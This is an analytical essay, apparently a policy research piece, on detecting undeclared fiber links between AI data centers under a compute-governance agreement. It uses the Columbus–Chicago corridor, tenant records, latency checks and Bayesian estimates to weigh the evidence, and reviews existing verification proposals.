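A declared location may be a mailing address, and a site of 90,000 chips probably has several buildings, so the inspector should outline the buildings on satellite images and measure from that outline. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight verification proposals, puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts and judges that satellite images reliably show data centers above that size. The main sign is cooling equipment much larger than an ordinary building of the same size would need.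 At that rate, each site would draw about 90 megawatts, so if the images show no such equipment at the declared coordinates, the coordinates are probably wrong. The judgment about satellite images is based on a single open-source classifier, which found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

The inspector then searches a route database twice around each outline. A narrow search, out to a few hundred meters, finds cables that could enter the buildings. A wide search covers the whole metropolitan area, because a site can use local fiber to reach a long-haul route miles away. A line near the site shows only that its carrier could plausibly serve it. If the list of carriers changes a lot when the narrow search grows from 300 to 500 meters, the result depends on how accurately the map places the cables. An empty list suggests that the map is missing routes,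 since a site this large must have some outside connection.

The inspector would learn little from the narrow search in Columbus. Zayo claims that its new route between the two cities connects to all major data centers in both. JSA's *Strengthening Columbus’ Digital Backbone with 102 Miles of Fiber*, a post by a telecom publicity firm, describes a 102-mile Lightpath network in Columbus that links data center campuses and has a large cloud company as its anchor customer. If both claims are right, most large sites in Columbus are close to at least two carriers' fiber, whether or not they have a link to Chicago.

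### Tracing the paths from Columbus to Chicago

To trace paths, the inspector treats the map as a network of cable stretches that meet at junctions. A junction is a place where strands in one cable can be connected to strands in another, such as a carrier's equipment building or a large data center. Two lines crossing on the map aren't enough to show a junction, because the cables may lie in separate trenches. The inspector therefore lets a path change carrier only where there is evidence that both carriers have equipment.

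Announcements alone are enough to find four candidate paths:

| Candidate path | Route miles | Status | Named customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightpath's new route through South Bend, Indiana | 392 | Under construction, due by the end of 2028 | None |
| Zayo's new direct route | 385 | Construction began by July 2025 | None |
| Zayo's older network | Not published | In service | None |
| Zayo's new route to Indianapolis, then another carrier to Chicago | At least 369 | Zayo's part under construction in April 2026 | Nvidia, on Zayo's part |

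Lightpath will dig 327 of its 392 miles new and use existing fiber for the rest. Converge Digest's *Zayo Adds Long-Haul Fiber Routes and Full 400G Enablement* (2025) gives July 16, 2025 as the date Zayo announced its direct route. The source for the older network is an earlier Zayo release, *Route to connect Columbus to Pittsburgh*, in which Zayo offered customers on that route connections to Indianapolis and Chicago over its existing fiber. The last path joins Zayo's new Columbus to Indianapolis route to the 201-mile conduit between Indianapolis and Chicago on the *InterTubes* map. Columbus and Indianapolis are about 168 miles apart in a straight line, so the path is at least about 369 miles long.

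Lightpath and Zayo are only two of the carriers in this corridor, and the number of possible paths grows quickly when a path can switch carriers. If four carriers have fiber on each of three stretches (metro Columbus, the long haul and metro Chicago) and can meet at both joins, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths. But the inspector has only 12 records to examine, one for each carrier on each stretch. The inspector should list the tenants on each stretch and look for a name that appears on all three lists. Anyone who holds strands from one site to the other must be on every list, though possibly under the names of different affiliates. A carrier that owns only one stretch can't make this comparison, because it doesn't know who rents the other two.

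Signal delay can be used to check the map. Columbus and Chicago are about 275 miles apart in a straight line, so a round trip through fiber takes at least 4.4 milliseconds. Round trips on the three paths with known lengths would take about 5.9, 6.2 and 6.3 milliseconds. If a carrier advertised a 5-millisecond round trip, there would have to be a shorter route than any of these. But an inspector who measured 6.3 milliseconds couldn't tell which of the three paths the signal had taken, because cables contain slack and the differences are tiny.

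Completion dates can rule out some paths. A path can't connect the two sites until every stretch is finished, so a model that finished training in 2026 can't have used Lightpath's route. Lightpath expects to open the southern part, from Columbus to South Bend, before the rest. A database could then mark the whole route as operational while the northern part is unfinished, so the inspector should check the status of each stretch.

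### Owners, possible tenants and innocent explanations

Public sources identify an owner for almost every stretch in the table but only one customer, which is on the part of a path that ends in Indianapolis. An inspector shouldn't infer the missing customers from deals on other routes. The Chicago to Columbus route isn't among the 15 corridors that Zayo listed in April 2026 for its agreement with Nvidia, so there is no good reason to assume that Nvidia has strands on it. In 2025 Zayo said it chose that route based on market modeling, which suggests it may have started digging without an anchor customer.

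Lightpath intends to sell conduit as well as strands. A company that bought conduit space and pulled its own cable through it would be missing from any list of strand tenants, so the inspector also needs a list of conduit buyers. For now, the possible tenants are the two site operators, their affiliates, and any cloud company or carrier that does business in both cities.

With a carrier's records, the inspector could test whether a tenant list is complete by counting strands. The tenants' strands, the carrier's own and the spare ones should add up to the number in the cable. If a 432-strand cable has 300 strands on the list and the carrier reports 60 spare, somebody holds the other 72 or the records are wrong.

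Innocent explanations are easy to find in this corridor. Lightpath cites a ranking by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield that puts Columbus sixth and Chicago ninth among the world's data center markets in 2025. An explanation that would fit any path is no use in sorting one from another, so the inspector should write down what each one predicts:

- **Through traffic.** When Zayo announced its Columbus to Ashburn, Virginia, route in 2018, it promoted the route as the fastest between Chicago and Ashburn. Strands that carry this traffic pass through Columbus and continue at both ends, so they don't terminate at either site.
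- **Backup and customer traffic.** The volume should be in proportion to the data the sites store and the requests they serve.
- **A second route.** The tenant should hold similar capacity between the same places on another path.
- **Resale.** The tenant should have several customers of its own on the strands.

A carrier or operator could check each of these predictions against a document it already has, but the inspector can't test any of them from a route database. A failed prediction counts against its explanation, for example if a supposed second route turns out to be the only one.

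### Comparing with the declarations and asking questions

Suppose the operator has declared two fiber pairs between the sites for backup, and a carrier's records show that the operator holds twelve. The ten undeclared pairs are about as many as the two sites would need for joint training, but large cloud companies also routinely order that many. The inspector can conclude only that the declaration may be incomplete. The carrier could have counted pairs that it has sold but not yet delivered, which the dates of the acceptance notices would show.

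The inspector should first ask the operator for a list of every fiber link that leaves each site, with its capacity and purpose. Asking about a particular route would reveal which link the inspector already knew about. The inspector can then ask the carriers to identify who holds strands or conduit on each stretch and where those strands end, and compare their answers with the operator's list. Asking for the same information about every pair of declared sites also makes the request less accusatory.

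Carriers could also identify who rents space at the amplifier sites along a route. Meta needs these sites on links longer than 150 km, and at that spacing a route of 385 or 392 miles (about 620 or 630 km) needs at least four. Lightpath plans eight small data centers along its route, with space, power and amplification. A tenant that lights its own strands has to put equipment in buildings like these. Finding one tenant's equipment in every building from end to end would be a better lead than finding its name on a lease. This wouldn't work for a customer that buys capacity on strands the carrier lights, because the carrier would own the amplifiers.

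Some questions will go unanswered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear nonproliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. Either rule would work best if the agreement specified which fiber records an operator must produce. Otherwise an operator could reasonably say that a carrier's confidentiality clause prevented it from answering.

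### How much a hit is worth

Suppose the inspector finds a high-count path between the sites. The probability that the sites are linked, meaning here that they are training one model together over fiber, depends on three inputs. One is the prior, the probability before the finding. The other two are how often the finding turns up for linked pairs of sites and how often for unlinked pairs. Bayes' rule combines them:

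probability after the finding = (prior × rate for linked pairs) ÷ (prior × rate for linked pairs + (1 − prior) × rate for unlinked pairs)

Every number here is an assumption, because nobody appears to have measured these inputs. The prior probability of a link is set at 1%. The chance that a high-count path exists is set at 95% for linked pairs and 85% for unlinked pairs, because cables that large now run along most busy corridors. With these numbers, finding such a path raises the probability of a link only slightly, from 1% to 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.8415), or 1.1%.

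Now suppose the inspector finds that one tenant holds strands from end to end, and assume this is true of 50% of linked pairs and 2% of unlinked ones. The probability that the sites are linked becomes 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.0198), or 20%. It rises because such a tenant is 25 times as common among linked pairs as among unlinked ones, while a high-count path is only about 1.1 times as common. Once the tenant is known, the size of the cable adds almost no further evidence.

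Forty-five declared sites make 990 pairs, or roughly 1,000. If ten of 1,000 pairs are linked, a search for high-count paths flags about 851 pairs, nearly all of them unlinked. A search for single tenants flags about 25, including five of the linked pairs, and misses the other five.

| Finding and assumptions | Prior | Linked pairs with the finding | Unlinked pairs with the finding | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
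|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-count path | 1% | 95% | 85% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| One tenant end to end | 1% | 50% | 2% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Same, links rarer | 0.1% | 50% | 2% | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Same, links more common | 10% | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5.4% |
| Same, innocent tenants more common | 1% | 50% | 10% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| One tenant, both sites run by the same cloud company | 1% | 90% | 60% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
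| One tenant, public sources only | 1% | 5% | 0.2% | 20% | 0.95% |

The result is very sensitive to the rate for unlinked pairs. Raising it from 2% to 10% cuts the probability from 20% to about 5%. The 2% figure is an average over very different pairs. Two sites that belong to different companies would seldom share a tenant for innocent reasons, while a cloud company with sites in both cities might well lease strands between them. If it does so for 60% of its unlinked pairs, finding it on the lease is only slightly stronger evidence than finding a high-count path.

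In the last row, the inspector has only public sources, so finds a tenant a tenth as often, whether or not the sites are linked. The probability of a link after a hit is still 20%, because the ratio of the hit rates for linked and unlinked pairs hasn't changed. But a search of 1,000 pairs would produce only two or three hits and probably miss all ten links.

### Choosing the prior and adding other evidence

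The 1% prior is a guess, and an inspector would have some grounds for changing it, including the length of the link. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulated training across two clusters between 0.3 and 1,000 km apart, with up to 8,192 chips in all. The best distance between the clusters was 10 to 100 km, and the Columbus to Chicago routes are more than 600 km long. This is a weak reason to start below 1% for this pair, because the simulated models were small by current standards (13 billion and 175 billion parameters), and delay matters less when a large run exchanges gradients only every ten seconds or so. Microsoft has also built a network for joint training between sites about 650 miles (1,050 km) apart.

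Other considerations raise the prior. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* predicts that power shortages will make training across several data centers more common, and suggests that large cloud companies could use the country's dark fiber to train over longer distances. Under a cap of 100,000 chips, two sites from the same developer with 90,000 chips each would deserve a higher prior than two small ones, since they would gain more from a link. The inspector should set the prior before looking at the maps, because otherwise the map evidence may influence the prior and be counted twice.

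Evidence of another kind can make a probability of 20% much higher. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a facility is running the inference it declared (answering users' requests) or has replaced it with training. Training makes the power draw rise and fall at a regular rate, 0.9 times per second in the paper's illustration, while the inference in its model doesn't. The equipment between the chips and the meter can hide this pattern by suppressing a narrow band of frequencies, so a reading without it doesn't rule out training.

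If, for illustration, such a test detects 80% of linked pairs and wrongly flags 5% of unlinked ones, a positive result after the tenant finding would raise the probability of a link from 20% to 80%. This assumes the two kinds of evidence are independent, which is plausible because errors in lease records and power readings have different causes. The test only fits sites that have declared inference. If both have declared training, the inspector would instead have to check whether their power draw rises and falls in step, as it should in data parallelism, where both sites finish each update together.

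### Whether ordinary cloud traffic explains nearly every path

Cloud companies, carriers and banks already have reasons to connect any two cities with large data centers. If the inspector's only evidence is a fiber route on a map between Columbus and Chicago, ordinary traffic explains it.

The objection also weakens the evidence from leases, though to a lesser degree. Cloud companies buy capacity ahead of demand, so a tenant with twelve fiber pairs and only enough traffic for two may simply expect to grow. An inspector who treated unused fiber as suspicious would have to question every large customer in the corridor.

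The objection is much weaker against a measurement of traffic. In the run estimated earlier for two sites of 90,000 chips, each site sends 32 terabytes of gradients roughly every ten seconds, an average of about 25 Tbit/s in each direction, or about 270 petabytes a day. That rate is more than half of the total bandwidth purchases in Zayo's annual report for 2024, though the total excludes traffic on customers' own dark fiber. Few backup systems would need to copy that much data every day between the same two buildings, and an operator that claimed to have one could be asked to show the storage.

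An inspector needs traffic records or an instrument at one end of the link to use that argument. The argument also assumes that the sites exchange gradients at every update. If they use a training method that exchanges less data, or split reinforcement learning between them, the traffic could be low enough for ordinary cloud use to explain.

### False alarms and missed links

In the example with 1,000 pairs, 20 of the 25 flagged pairs are false positives. If inspectors had seven visits a year, the number the United States asked for in the 1963 test ban talks, and chose flagged pairs at random, they would expect to find one or two of the ten links. On the other five or six visits they would find nothing, and host governments would notice. Document requests cost less than visits, so it makes sense to use them to clear most of the 20 before anyone travels.

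Map errors can create false alarms too. Two tenants with similar names may look like one, or a database may record a wavelength rented on another company's fiber as leased fiber strands. The way to check is to ask for the contract or acceptance notice for each stretch. An operator accused because of a map error would have good reason to distrust the next request.

Missed links are harder to study because nobody knows how many there are. The procedure can miss links because public sources omit some tenants and private cables. It would also miss a link to an undeclared third site, because it starts from two declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images and power records would reveal most undeclared sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner made no effort to hide them, and that smaller ones become hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

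Finding no sign of a link on the Columbus to Chicago corridor is therefore weak evidence against one. Even if the inspector searched carriers' records and found no common tenant, the probability of a link would fall only from 1% to 0.5% under the assumptions above. An inspector should report "no tenant found in these records" and list the records searched, rather than report "no link", because the search can't rule one out.

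### Where the method works best

The method works better where there are few routes. Suppose both sites are in thinly populated country, several hundred miles apart, and each has a cable to the nearest large city. Any data center needs a cable like that to reach its customers. A third cable running directly between the sites is stronger evidence that they are used together, particularly if it is new, passes no town of any size and has no other known customer. Most innocent explanations are then unlikely, because there is no through traffic to carry and nobody to resell capacity to. The cable could still be for backup or a second route to the internet.

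If such a cable exists for 40% of linked pairs in remote places and 1% of unlinked ones, finding it raises the probability of a link from the same 1% prior to 29%, even if the inspector doesn't know the tenant. The finding is also easier to verify, because digging a new trench leaves permit records and disturbed ground, and a single carrier or construction company can probably say who paid.

A negative result is also more informative there. If only one route connects the area to anywhere else, its owner's records cover nearly every possible path. If a link would show in those records 95% of the time and 1% of unlinked pairs would cause a false alarm, a clean search would cut the probability of a link from 1% to about 0.05%.

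Some corridors fall between the two extremes, such as Atlanta to Ashburn, where Zayo is building one of its new routes under the agreement with Nvidia. Northern Virginia has so many data centers that a new route to it needs no special explanation. Inspectors with limited time should probably rank pairs of sites by how few routes connect them, and start with the pairs that have one or two. However, a developer would probably not choose its sites to make inspection easier, and most of the large American sites are near busy fiber for commercial reasons.

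### What verification proposals expect of links between sites

Proposals for verifying AI agreements cover connections between chips but give little attention to the cables between towns. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, five of the eight proposals restrict bandwidth or latency in the hardware. The comparison has no category for fiber route maps or cable registers, but they could fit under information gathering, next to building permits and company documents. Scher and colleagues include open-source intelligence, which could cover route data, among the ways to locate AI chips.

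The neglect makes sense if the rest of the system works. Joint training by two declared sites would be an escape from the control regime, in Koopmanschap and Barten's terms, because both sites are already monitored. They consider this problem solvable with on-site inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. Route data would therefore matter mainly under a weaker agreement, such as the per-site cap, or in the years before the stronger monitoring is ready.

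Several proposals do recognize the problem that links between sites create:

- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that without distributed training, inspectors could concentrate on data centers with about 100,000 H100s, which are probably easy to find. It expects training across sites to become practical for some developers, partly because cloud companies are investing in bandwidth between their data centers, and warns that even small progress could require "very invasive monitoring".
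- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers a legal cap on how fast chips can connect to one another, but doubts its long-term value as distributed training improves. It would use a cap only alongside measures that track total computing over time, because a developer's activity could be hard to piece together from disconnected clusters.
- Scher and colleagues chose their limit of 25 gigabits per second so that home internet connections would fall below it and training spread over many small clusters would be difficult. They also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters for the second reason.
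- *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* wants inspectors to know how a cluster is configured and which devices belong to it, since a developer could otherwise report only part of a training run.

These proposals mostly assume that better training methods will overcome distance, and they look to the chips for verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblower programs and national intelligence, and classes open-source information as a less robust supplement. A commercial route map seems to belong in that supplementary category, since a high-count path raises the probability only from 1% to 1.1%.

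Another proposal would depend on knowing where the fiber is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all traffic entering and leaving a data center, which means installing it on "every link with the outside world". The design is for sites that answer outside customers' requests, and the paper takes 100 Gbit/s as a typical speed for a link at a data center's edge. A 500 Tbit/s training link would have the capacity of 5,000 such links, so recording its traffic would be a much bigger job. The paper notes that taps at the boundary don't directly prevent covert work inside, and suggests adding taps on the network between the chips.

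The design also leaves out how to prevent secret communication devices, and taps on the known links would miss an unlisted cable. A route map could help a little here. Before installing the taps, inspectors could use it to find carriers with fiber nearby, compare them with the operator's list of links, ask each carrier whether it serves the site, and look for the cables on the ground. If a carrier says it serves the site but isn't on the operator's list, inspectors have another link to tap, whatever it carries.
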